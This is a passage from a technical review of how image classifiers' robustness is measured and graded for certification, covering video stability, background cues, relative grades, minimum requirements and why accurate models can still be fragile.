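Poor frames account for only a small part of the drop. When Shankar and colleagues removed the frames that annotators had rejected, the drop for a ResNet-152 retrained on video fell only from 16.2 to 14.6 points. Training on noisy, blurred or compressed images did not help. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images dropped by 15.6 points, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50. Retraining ResNet-50 on video raised its anchor accuracy to 80.8%, but it still lost 15.1 points.

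Another approach is to smooth a model's outputs over time. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, add small modules to an image model and leave its own weights unchanged. Each module mixes a current value $z_t$ with the smoothed value from the previous frame:

$$\tilde z_t=\beta z_t+(1-\beta)\tilde z_{t-1}.$$

A small $\beta$ steadies the outputs but slows the response. With $\beta=0.2$, about a third of an old value remains five frames after the scene changes. A controller network therefore compares the current frame with the previous one and sets $\beta$ separately for each value, so smoothing can be strong where the scene is still and weak where it changes.

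Training minimizes the errors plus a penalty for changes between neighboring outputs. If $y_t$ is the correct output at frame $t$, $\hat y_t$ is the model's output and $\delta$ is a distance, the total for a clip of $\tau$ frames is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\delta(\hat y_t,y_t)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\delta(\hat y_t,\hat y_{t+1}).$$

Dutson and colleagues prove that correct outputs remain the best solution as long as $\lambda$ is below 1/2. The reason is the triangle inequality,

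$$\delta(y_t,y_{t+1})\le\delta(y_t,\hat y_t)+\delta(\hat y_t,\hat y_{t+1})+\delta(\hat y_{t+1},y_{t+1}).$$

Summing this over the clip counts each error at most twice, so when $\lambda$ is below 1/2, steadier outputs can never reduce the instability penalty by more than they increase the error loss. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\tau-1$, the best solution is to repeat the first output on every later frame. With clips of eight frames and $\lambda=8$, the trained models did produce almost constant outputs, like the toucan classifier.

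With a suitable $\lambda$, the modules worked well on several tasks. When random patches of the video were black, they cut the frame-to-frame variation of a distance-estimation model by more than half and left its accuracy about the same. Under JPEG compression, they cut the variation by a third, but the average relative error rose from 5.7% to 6.5%. Dutson and colleagues did not test classification, so the benefit for ImageNet models is unproven. A buyer who adds such smoothing would need to retest the whole system, since a certificate for the original model doesn't cover the modified system.

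### How much information a sequence carries

Correlated frames also make a test look larger than it is. A thousand sequences with 30 comparisons each give 30,000 comparisons, but if a model flips once in a sequence, it is more likely to flip again in the same one. The formula for averaging blocks of pixels applies here too. With $k$ sequences, $m$ comparisons in each and an average correlation $\rho$ between comparisons from the same sequence, the effective sample size is

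$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For a correlation of 0.3, this gives

$$\frac{1{,}000\times 30}{1+29\times 0.3}=\frac{30{,}000}{9.7}\approx 3{,}100.$$

The test is only as informative as 3,100 independent comparisons. For a model with a flip probability of 0.08, the standard error is 0.005, about three times the 0.0016 obtained by treating all 30,000 comparisons as independent. Doubling the number of sequences would double the effective sample size, but lengthening them hardly helps, because even infinitely long sequences would raise it only to $1{,}000/0.3$, or about 3,300.

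The value 0.3 is only an example, and a tester can estimate the effective size without knowing $\rho$. If $p$ is the overall flip probability and $V$ is the variance of the flip probability across sequences, then $n_{\text{eff}}\approx k\,p(1-p)/V$. The loss of information matters little on the full ImageNet-P, which has 50,000 sequences for each perturbation, but it matters much more to a buyer who has recorded a few hundred clips.

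Worst-frame accuracy avoids the problem because it counts each video only once, as right or wrong. A certificate could include this accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, along with the number of videos, without further labeling. Testing on a buyer's own clips takes more work because someone has to check that neighboring frames look alike.

### Backgrounds that give the class away

Photographs of the same object often have similar backgrounds, which a classifier can learn as evidence for the class. Suppose that 90% of sea lion photographs and 10% of dog photographs show water. In a test with equal numbers of both, labeling every photograph with water "sea lion" and every other photograph "dog" is right 90% of the time. This rule is right 50% of the time if the backgrounds are random, and 10% if they are swapped. ImageNet's validation images have much the same backgrounds as its training images,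 so relying on such a rule can improve clean accuracy.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of backgrounds with ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, from either the same group or a random one. Both versions have the same pasting flaws, so the gap in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. The models in the table were trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

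| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Unaltered ImageNet-9 | Same-group background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 67.9 | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2 | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | 80.0 | 96.8 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |

ResNet-50's accuracy is 19.9 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on the original images, but it falls by 13.9 points even when the new background comes from the same group as the object. The remaining gap of 6.0 points is the effect of the background, which a tester without that control would overstate more than threefold. EfficientNet-B0 has nearly the same clean accuracy as ResNet-50, but its gap is twice as large.

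Xiao and colleagues trained models only on image backgrounds, and these models classified 40% to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. More accurate models were generally better at using backgrounds but also coped better with misleading ones, so greater accuracy doesn't have to mean greater dependence on the background.

Object size matters too. ImageNet objects fill about half the picture on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) removed the objects from their images, filled the holes, and placed shrunken versions of the objects in the center of a 224-pixel image, on either their own background or a random one. The table gives percent accuracy for ResNet-50 and for ConvNeXt-Base, a stronger network also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

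| Object width (pixels) | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | ConvNeXt-Base, own background | ConvNeXt-Base, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 72.4 | 55.9 | 79.8 | 67.4 |
| 84 | 62.2 | 23.4 | 74.4 | 50.8 |
| 56 | 45.8 | 11.8 | 59.6 | 20.2 |

On unaltered images, this ResNet-50 was 80.2% accurate and ConvNeXt-Base 85.9%. When the object was 56 pixels wide and covered a sixteenth of the picture, ResNet-50 was right almost four times as often on the object's own background as on a random one. Background cues are therefore likely to matter much more than the ImageNet-9 gaps suggest for buyers whose cameras show small, distant objects.

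Newer training methods haven't removed the reliance on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training an image encoder on captioned images. On ImageNet-9, all three encoders were 11 to 12 points less accurate with random backgrounds than with same-group backgrounds, a gap about twice that of the ResNet-50 from 2020. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2 models, which learn from very large collections of unlabeled images, have larger gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, which masks parts of the image, had a gap of 2.4 points.

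Other objects in the scene can also act as cues. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared photographs of objects beside their usual neighbors, such as a toaster with a microwave, and beside unusual ones, such as a toaster with a car. Models from five families scored 5 to 11 points lower with unusual neighbors. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

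An average score can hide these failures when unusual backgrounds are rare. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. A ResNet-50 retrained on this set was 93.6% accurate overall but only 74.9% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Without those 240 pictures in training, its accuracy on the worst combination was 33.4%.

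A certification test that uses unusual backgrounds must pair objects with backgrounds in the same way for every model. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) tests whether a single pairing can be hard for many classifiers. Li cut out eight kinds of objects, pasted them onto eight kinds of backgrounds, and searched all 40,320 ways of giving each kind of object its own kind of background. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing and 20 others to test it.

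On new photographs, the test classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest pairing. These averages exclude six of the 20 classifiers because pasting objects back onto their own backgrounds changed those classifiers' number of correct answers by more than 1% of the pictures. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused most of the drop. Without those objects and backgrounds, the drop was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion. No two classifiers reliably swapped ranks, so the hardest pairing is better for revealing a weakness than for ranking models.

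Background cues are the easiest of the three kinds of correlation to add to a certificate, because ImageNet-9 can test for them without new photographs. The certificate could show accuracy on same-group and random backgrounds side by side. A large gap isn't always a reason to reject a model. Using water as a cue helps if the model will only be shown boats on water, but it can cause errors if the model must also recognize boats on trailers. Buyers with a fixed camera could photograph the empty scene and paste validation objects into it at the size they expect. They should also paste each object back onto its original background, as Li did, to find out how many errors come from the pasting itself.

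## Turning scores into grades

The letters on the care label depend on which other models are in the comparison. For each property, Morik and colleagues divided the models into four equal groups (quantiles) and gave the best group an A and the worst a D. They tested only four models, so each group holds one model and each letter is that model's rank.

The paper includes full labels only for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Large, but the same rule gives the letter grades for AlexNet and VGG11. The table shows each grade with the value it is based on. Noise values are in millionths.

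| Model | Accuracy | Corr | Pert | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | D (56.52%) | B (1.00) | D (0.11) | C (0.24) |
| VGG11 | C (69.02%) | D (1.18) | A (0.06) | A (15.62) |
| ResNet-18 | B (69.76%) | C (1.02) | C (0.08) | D (0.12) |
| MobileNetV3-Large | A (74.04%) | A (0.94) | B (0.07) | B (0.49) |

These letters agree with the paper's summary, which gives ResNet-18 C to D for robustness and MobileNetV3-Large A to B. The summary also rules out interpreting the rule as giving each grade an equal range of values. VGG11's Noise score is so far ahead that the other three models, including MobileNetV3-Large, would then all get a D.

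Ranks don't show how far apart the models' scores are. In accuracy, ResNet-18 (B) and VGG11 (C) differ by 0.74 percentage points, or 370 of the 50,000 validation images, while VGG11 and AlexNet (D) differ by 12.5 points, or 6,250 images. In the Noise column, the A and B scores differ by a factor of 32, and the C and D scores by a factor of two.

### One model, four letters

ResNet-18 can get any of the four accuracy grades without any change to the model. The table uses clean errors from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) for the two models not on the care label, ResNet-50 (76.1% accurate) and VGG-19 (72.4%).

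| Models compared with ResNet-18 | ResNet-18's rank | Accuracy grade |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG11 | 1 of 3 | A |
| AlexNet, VGG11, MobileNetV3-Large | 2 of 4 | B |
| ResNet-50, VGG11, MobileNetV3-Large | 3 of 4 | C |
| ResNet-50, VGG-19, MobileNetV3-Large | 4 of 4 | D |

Each row adds or replaces one model. Three models don't divide evenly into four groups, but the best value in a column always gets an A.

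Morik and colleagues acknowledge that testing more models would refine the grades. It would also make them more stable. In a comparison of 100 models, adding one more can move at most one existing model across each of the three boundaries between grades. But a model's grade would still fall over the years as better models arrived, so a certificate with relative grades should list the compared models and the date.

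Adding or removing other models can't change which of two models ranks higher in a single column, but it can when ranks are combined across columns. Suppose a buyer adds up each model's ranks for Corr, Pert and Noise, so that a lower sum is better. MobileNetV3-Large has 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and VGG11 has 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Removing AlexNet moves VGG11 up to third place for Corr, and the two models tie at 5. Removing ResNet-18 as well lowers VGG11's sum to 4, which puts it ahead. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes the same instability in benchmarks that combine ranks across tasks. In one of its examples, adding the language model Llama-2 changed the order of models near the top of a leaderboard.

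### Is ResNet-18 unfit for safety-critical use?

Morik and colleagues warned about ResNet-18 because it got Cs and a D for robustness, but the same model would have earned better grades against weaker competitors. In the 2019 results for AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, ResNet-18 ranks second on relative mCE and first on mean flip rate. Those ranks would give it a B and an A, the same grades that led Morik and colleagues to call MobileNetV3-Large "less vulnerable".

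A top grade doesn't prove that a model is safe either. VGG11 got its A for Noise by withstanding changes of about 1/251 of a brightness step, and MobileNetV3-Large has an A for Corr although corruption raises its error almost as much as AlexNet's. The grades also can't support the wider warning about deep networks, because half the letters in every column are A or B regardless of how good the four models are.

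A relative grade doesn't show whether a classifier is accurate enough for a particular use. ResNet-18 mislabels 30.2% of unaltered photographs and gets a B, while MobileNetV3-Large gets an A. Suppose a camera system checks 2,000 objects a day and its operator can accept one wrong label. If the objects are as hard to classify as ImageNet photographs, ResNet-18 will make about 605 errors a day and MobileNetV3-Large about 519. Both are far too inaccurate for this job, but they might be acceptable in a program that suggests captions for a person to check.

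### Fixed scales and weighted totals

Certifiers have several alternatives to relative grades.

| Rule | What the certifier must choose | Can another model change the result? | Can a strength offset a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative grade | The models to compare | Yes | Not while each property has its own letter |
| Fixed threshold | A boundary for each grade | No | Not while each property has its own letter |
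| Weighted total | Weights and a pass mark | Only if the scores are relative | Yes |
| Minimum for every criterion | A required value for each | No | No |

One way to keep the scale fixed is to choose a permanent reference model, as *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks* (2023) proposes for energy labels. The reference scores 1 on every property, a model with 20% higher accuracy scores 1.2 for accuracy, and experts divide the scale into five grades. With AlexNet as the reference, ResNet-18's accuracy score would be 69.76/56.52, or about 1.23, whichever other models were tested. The later STREP software rescales against the best model instead, so a new best model lowers the scores of all the others.

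A fixed reference makes grades stable, but being 1.23 times as accurate as a network from 2012 is not a safety requirement. Practitioners interviewed by Fischer and colleagues had trouble with this kind of scoring. The researchers coded 14 passages as confusion about relative scores and colors, and a cloud engineer asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Users can't answer that question from the label unless a requirement is stated.

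Another 20 passages concerned how the separate ratings combine into one. The 2023 proposal takes a weighted median, the middle rating after weighting. If five equally weighted properties are rated A, B, B, B and E, the overall grade is B, and it would still be B if the E were a C. Several interviewees liked being able to set the weights themselves. One development engineer described finding out what the boss wanted, setting the weights to match and printing the label. That is convenient for choosing a model within a company, but a seller could do the same to make a product look better.

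Rankings based on weighted totals can be sensitive to the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) tested this on a ranking of language models that averages six benchmarks. With 10,000 sets of random weights, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 models came first at least once. Even with weights close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of trials. Dropping one benchmark that largely duplicated another moved the leader to fourth place.

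A total can also rank a useless model first. With four points for an A, three for a B, two for a C and one for a D, the "toucan" classifier would score 13 out of 16 if it replaced AlexNet in the care label comparison. It would get a D for accuracy but an A for each of Corr, Pert and Noise, because its answer never changes. MobileNetV3-Large would score 11, VGG11 9 and ResNet-18 7.

### Minimum requirements

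A minimum for accuracy would reject the toucan classifier at once. Let $s_k$ be a model's score on criterion $k$, $w_k$ the weight of that criterion, with all weights adding up to 1, and $T$ the pass mark. A weighted total passes the model if

$$\sum_k w_k s_k \ge T,$$

while a rule with minimum requirements $t_k$ passes it only if

$$s_k \ge t_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Under the weighted total, a model can make up for a shortfall of $\delta$ points on one criterion of weight $w$ if its other scores are higher by an average of $w\delta/(1-w)$. With four equally weighted criteria, an extra 10 points on each of the other three make up for a shortfall of 30.

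This example uses two imaginary models for an outdoor camera. Stability is the share of neighboring frames that get the same prediction. All figures are percentages, and the pass mark for the total is 70.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in blur | Accuracy in fog | Stability | Equally weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 65 | 50 | 50 | 85 | none |
| Model P | 82 | 74 | 35 | 95 | 71.5 |
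| Model Q | 72 | 60 | 56 | 90 | 69.5 |

The weighted total passes model P, which is wrong on about two thirds of foggy pictures, and rejects model Q. The minimum requirements reject P and pass Q, which is clearly the right result for a camera beside a foggy road.

Certifiers can also require minimums for both the overall score and each of its parts. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which introduces an index for rating AI systems and their producers, recommends both when the index guides purchasing or safety-critical use. In those cases, it also counts missing evidence as zero. If an image classifier's certificate followed this rule, an untested corruption would count as failed.

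Minimum requirements can let a tiny difference decide the result. If the minimum accuracy is 50%, a model scoring 49.9% fails and one scoring 50.1% passes, although the two results are practically the same. With 50,000 test images, the standard error at that accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points. The problem grows with the number of criteria. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 15 independent tests has only a 46% chance of passing them all. The real chance would be higher because results on different corruptions are correlated, but certifiers should still decide in advance how to treat results this close to a minimum.

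### Six driver-monitoring models, none eligible

In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) applied minimum requirements to six compact networks that classify a driver's eyes as open or closed, which can help detect drowsiness. All six started from ImageNet weights, and Florez-Zela retrained them on pictures of eyes.

The speed requirement was to process a pair of eyes within 33.3 milliseconds, or 30 pairs a second, in at least 95% of runs on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. The safety requirement was a recall of at least 50% for both open eyes and blinks under each of 21 test conditions: 15 with noise, three with changed brightness and three with motion blur. Recall is the share of a class that a model identifies correctly. The model also could not collapse, meaning put nearly every picture in the same class. For this test, Florez-Zela used 77,119 video frames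 of 11 people, and no model was tested on a person who appeared in its training data.

| Model | Time per pair, 95th percentile (ms) | Lowest recall (%) | Conditions with collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 10 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 23.6 | 18.2 | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46.9 | 16.2 | 0 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 50.9 | 0.6 | 5 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 52.7 | 30.5 | 0 |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 64.1 | 0.0 | 15 |

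Two of the six models were fast enough, but none met the safety requirement, so Florez-Zela declared no model eligible and did not relax the thresholds afterward. All six had been at least 97.9% accurate on clean images from a different eye dataset.

Florez-Zela also recalculated an older weighted score for four of the models, based on accuracy, explainability, efficiency and robustness. ShuffleNetV2 came first under all three preset weightings, including one named "Safety", and under about 75% of 176,851 other combinations of weights. In the safety test, however, the same architecture classified every open eye as a blink under severe noise, a recall of zero. Anyone who relied on the total would therefore have chosen a model that failed this test, although the older score used different robustness measurements, so the scoring rule alone doesn't explain the difference.

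Tossing a coin would give a recall of about 50% for both classes, so passing the 50% minimum would prove little, and Florez-Zela stresses that the test is not a safety certification. Failing is much more informative, although the rule treats two very different errors alike. MobileNetV3-Large failed because it mistook up to 82% of open eyes for blinks, which would mainly cause false alarms, but it never missed more than 23% of blinks. DeiT-Tiny had the highest minimum recall of the six, but under severe noise it missed 69% of blinks, which is probably worse in a system meant to notice closed eyes. A carmaker could reasonably set a separate minimum for each kind of error.

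### A checklist without a pass mark

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) used a points system instead. Eniolade trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. On held-out patients from the same hospital, all five ranked every sick patient above every healthy one. Eniolade then tested the classifiers against eight criteria on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

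| Criterion | Requirement | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one | at least 0.85 | 0.48–0.58 |
| Calibration error | at most 0.10 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Change in calibration error between hospitals | at most 0.05 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Share of answer sets that include the correct answer | at least 0.90 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Change in that share between hospitals | at most 0.05 | 0.57–0.76 |
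| Share of patients who get a single answer | at least 0.70 | 0.47–1.00 |
| Gap in calibration error between age groups | below 0.05 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Public code | automatic pass | passed |

The answer sets come from conformal prediction, which lists possible answers instead of giving just one and aims to include the correct answer for at least 90% of patients. Each criterion was worth two points, or one if the model came within 20% of the requirement. Four models scored 4 out of 16 and the fifth scored 2.

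Even these few points overstate how well the models perform. Every model got two of them because its code is public. The four better models got the other two for giving most patients a single answer, but those answers were usually wrong. Logistic regression gave every patient a single answer, and only 24% of those answers were correct. Eniolade acknowledges that the share of single answers means little without the share of correct ones.

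The test was also unusually harsh. Only 23 of the 97 patients had the disease. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian hospital. Eniolade calls it a stress test, and it doesn't show how the models would perform at a hospital that recorded all the inputs.

Eniolade concludes that no model passed, although the checklist sets no pass mark for the total score. The scores are so low that any sensible pass mark would give the same verdict. The total could be misleading for a better set of models, because a model that could not tell sick patients from healthy ones would lose only two points and could still score 14 out of 16. Making the ability to tell them apart a compulsory criterion would fail such a model, whatever the pass mark.

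## Why an accurate model can rank poorly

ResNet-18 classifies slightly more photographs correctly than VGG11, yet ranks below it on the care label for both Pert and Noise. This can happen because accuracy depends only on whether the correct class has the highest score. Robustness also depends on how far that score is above the next highest, and on how quickly the gap shrinks when the image changes.

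### Margins and sensitivity

Suppose a change to an image $x$ moves the score of each class $j$ by $\Delta_j$. The prediction can flip only if some rival class gains at least the whole margin on the predicted class:

$$m(x) \le \Delta_{\text{rival}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}} \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

The last step holds because two numbers in a list can differ by at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the list as a vector. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove the inequality for any classifier and any change to the image. The inequality also avoids the difficulty of comparing margins between models, because doubling every score a network produces doubles both sides and leaves the ratio of the margin to the movement unchanged.

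If the scores can move by at most $L$ per unit of change in the image, no change smaller than $m(x)/(\sqrt2 L)$ can flip the prediction. The smallest such $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, which Luo (2025) describes in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* as its worst-case sensitivity to small changes.

Two imaginary models show how much margins can matter. Noise moves each model's margins by a random, normally distributed amount. Model A is 80% accurate, and its correct predictions all have a margin of 0.5 standard deviations of that noise. Model B is 75% accurate, with margins of 2 standard deviations. A correct prediction survives the noise with probability $\Phi(0.5) = 0.691$ for A and $\Phi(2) = 0.977$ for B. If wrong predictions stay wrong, the accuracies in noise are

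$$\text{A: } 0.80\times0.691 \approx 0.55, \qquad \text{B: } 0.75\times0.977 \approx 0.73.$$

Model A is 5 points more accurate than model B on clean images but 18 points less accurate on noisy ones. Assuming that wrong predictions stay wrong under noise is reasonable with 1,000 classes, because a wrong prediction that changes has many other wrong classes to change to. Even if noise corrected wrong predictions as easily as it spoiled right ones, A would reach only 61% and B 74%. The strength of the noise matters more than this assumption. With noise about a third as strong, the two models would tie, and with still less noise A would win. A buyer therefore needs to know how noisy the camera is before choosing a model.

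### How many flips accuracy allows

Accuracy does set limits on the flip probability, but they are wide. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be a model's error rates on two frames of the same scenes. If the model is right on both frames of a pair, it gives the same answer twice, so a flip requires at least one error. If it is right on exactly one frame, it must have flipped, and the share of such pairs is at least the difference between the error rates. Together,

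$$|e_1-e_2| \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{flip}) \;\le\; e_1+e_2.$$

A model with 25% error on each frame can flip on 0% to 50% of pairs. It never flips if it gives the same wrong answers both times, and it flips on half the pairs if its errors fall on different scenes in the two frames. Model A in the noise example has error rates of 20% and 45% and flips on 25% of pairs, the minimum for those error rates, because each of its flips turns a right answer into a wrong one.

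If neighboring frames are about as hard as clean photographs, the two models on the care label, ResNet-18 and VGG11, could flip on up to 60% and 62% of pairs. Their measured flip probabilities are far lower, at 8% and 6%. The difference in their accuracy is less than one point and has almost no effect on which ranks higher.

Predictions can also be stable and mostly wrong. Kalita and Singh tested models with six mild changes, such as a rotation of two degrees or a 10% increase in brightness. A ResNet-18 with a new last layer for retinal scans was only 62.9% accurate, but its predictions stayed the same in 91.3% of the tests, partly because some diseases were rare in the training data and the model seldom predicted them. They reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The model then recognized only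 9% of birds and cats, but its predictions for them stayed the same in 82% of the tests.

### Aliasing

Some of the difference in robustness between equally accurate networks comes from how they shrink images. Convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet halve the width and height of their feature maps several times. One common method is to keep only every second value. This turns a row of fine stripes with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 0, or into 1, 1, 1 if the picture moves by one pixel. The stripes become a flat area whose brightness depends on where the camera pointed. This is called aliasing, and it happens when a pattern too fine for the new grid turns into a coarser pattern that was never in the picture. Fine-grained noise turns into coarse noise in the same way. Averaging each pair of values before shrinking avoids the problem in this example, because it gives 0.5 whether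 or not the picture has moved.

*Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy based on this idea. It replaces every downsampling step with a discrete wavelet transform, which splits a feature map into one half-size map of broad patterns and three of fine detail. The network keeps only the map of broad patterns. With the simplest wavelet, Haar, this is equivalent to averaging blocks of four values, apart from a constant factor. The replacement adds no weights and increases ResNet-18's computation by about 12%.

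The table compares ordinary networks with versions that use the Cohen (3,3) wavelet. Noise mCE is the mean corruption error over the three noise corruptions of ImageNet-C, and lower is better. The last two columns show the percentage of the time that the model makes the same prediction for two differently shifted copies of an image.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | With wavelet | Noise mCE (%) | With wavelet | Same after shift (%) | With wavelet |
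|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 69.76 | 71.55 | 88.97 | 81.02 | 85.11 | 87.71 |
| ResNet34 | 73.30 | 74.51 | 83.10 | 74.30 | 87.56 | 89.11 |
| VGG16bn | 73.37 | 74.40 | 87.62 | 88.28 | 89.24 | 91.32 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.65 | 75.44 | 82.29 | 78.31 | 88.81 | 89.91 |
| ResNet50 | 76.15 | 76.71 | 81.31 | 75.04 | 89.20 | 90.68 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37 | 78.51 | 75.28 | 69.82 | 89.81 | 91.33 |

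All six networks became more accurate and more stable under shifts, and all but VGG16bn became more robust to noise. A follow-up, *WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021), also used wavelets to clean the noisy pictures before an ordinary ResNet18 classified them. That lowered the ResNet18's noise mCE only from 88.97% to 87.77%, while building the best wavelet into the network lowered it to 80.38% without any cleaning. The comparison supports the aliasing explanation, although the paper tested only one fairly mild cleaning method.

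Two models with almost the same accuracy can differ in robustness. The ordinary versions of VGG16bn and ResNet34 differ in accuracy by 0.07 points, or 35 of the 50,000 validation images. Under noise, ResNet34 leads by 4.5 points of mCE, which is about four percentage points of error, or 2,000 images. Under shifts, VGG16bn leads by 1.7 points. The care label shows the same pattern for smaller models in these families, with VGG11 ahead for Pert and ResNet-18 ahead for Corr.

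Changing the wavelet can also alter one kind of robustness while barely changing accuracy. With the db5 wavelet, ResNet34 was 73.41% accurate, almost the same as the ordinary version, but its noise mCE was ten points better, at 73.15%. Its scores for blur, weather and digital corruptions were all slightly worse. Some of the ten-point improvement may be chance, because the closely related wavelets db4 and db6 gave noise mCEs of 78.96% and 82.02%.

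### Fine detail and texture

A network's robustness also depends on which image features it uses. Natural photographs have most of their energy in broad patterns, and Luo describes the decline toward finer ones as roughly a power law. If power falls with the square of the frequency, patterns ten times finer have a hundredth of the power. Independent pixel noise is equally strong at every frequency, so their signal-to-noise ratio is also 100 times lower. A classifier that relies on these finer patterns can do very well on clean photographs and fail on noisy ones taken in poor light. Blur also reduces its accuracy by removing the same detail.

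Li and colleagues built another version of ResNet18 that kept the fine detail by averaging all four wavelet maps. With the Cohen (2,2) wavelet, its noise mCE was 86.02%, compared with 80.38% for the version that discarded the detail. It was also less accurate on clean images, at 69.24% compared with 71.62%.

Kalita and Singh's tests of six mild image changes support the same conclusion. For each change, they measured the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of the original and changed images, and how often the prediction flipped. The figures below are averages for four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and given a new last layer for CIFAR-10.

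| Change | Mean distance | Predictions that flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 10% higher | 19.1 | 2.8 |
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| Contrast, 10% higher | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Faint Gaussian noise | 2.6 | 6.1 |

Compared with the change in brightness, JPEG compression moved the images half as far but flipped almost eight times as many predictions, and noise moved them about a seventh as far but flipped twice as many. Relative to how far they moved the images, the three changes that mostly affect fine detail (compression, blur and noise) flipped the most predictions. The percentages would be lower for ordinary photographs, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and the networks received enlarged copies. On STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels wide, compression flipped 5.1% of predictions and brightness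 flipped 0.9%.

Texture is a large part of this fine detail. To test whether a model relies on texture or shape, researchers use pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A model that classifies this picture as an elephant has relied on texture. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) defines shape bias as the share of decisions that match the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way tend to rely on texture, and *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work linking this tendency to their sensitivity to blur.

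Texture, like background, helps identify objects in clean photographs. Elephant skin nearly always belongs to an elephant, so a model can gain accuracy by using texture. Hesse and colleagues point out that more shape bias isn't always better, since some applications benefit from attention to texture. Fabric sorting is an obvious example, as long as the images are in focus.

### What the training rewards

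Developers who train and select models on clean images have little reason to prefer model B to model A. If they add noisy copies to the training images, an image classified correctly by a small margin adds to the training loss, because the model misclassifies many of its noisy copies. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies only 100 fewer clean validation images than the ordinary model, and about 5,000 more of every 50,000 corrupted images. A ranking by clean accuracy would still put the ordinary model first.

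Adversarial training involves a larger trade-off. Hesse and colleagues compared adversarially trained models with ordinary versions of the same networks. The adversarially trained models had better adversarial robustness and more shape bias, but significantly lower accuracy.

### Chance differences between training runs

Two copies of a network trained the same way can still differ in robustness because of the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 75.9% ± 0.11, but their robustness to altered images remained uncertain.

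The paper calls this problem underspecification, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well. It illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early case numbers grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values $\beta=0.3$, $D=5$ and $\beta=0.2$, $D=10$ both give growth of 0.1 per day, so early data cannot distinguish them. Yet about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 15% in the second. In the same way, classifiers with the same accuracy on clean images can perform very differently on corrupted ones.

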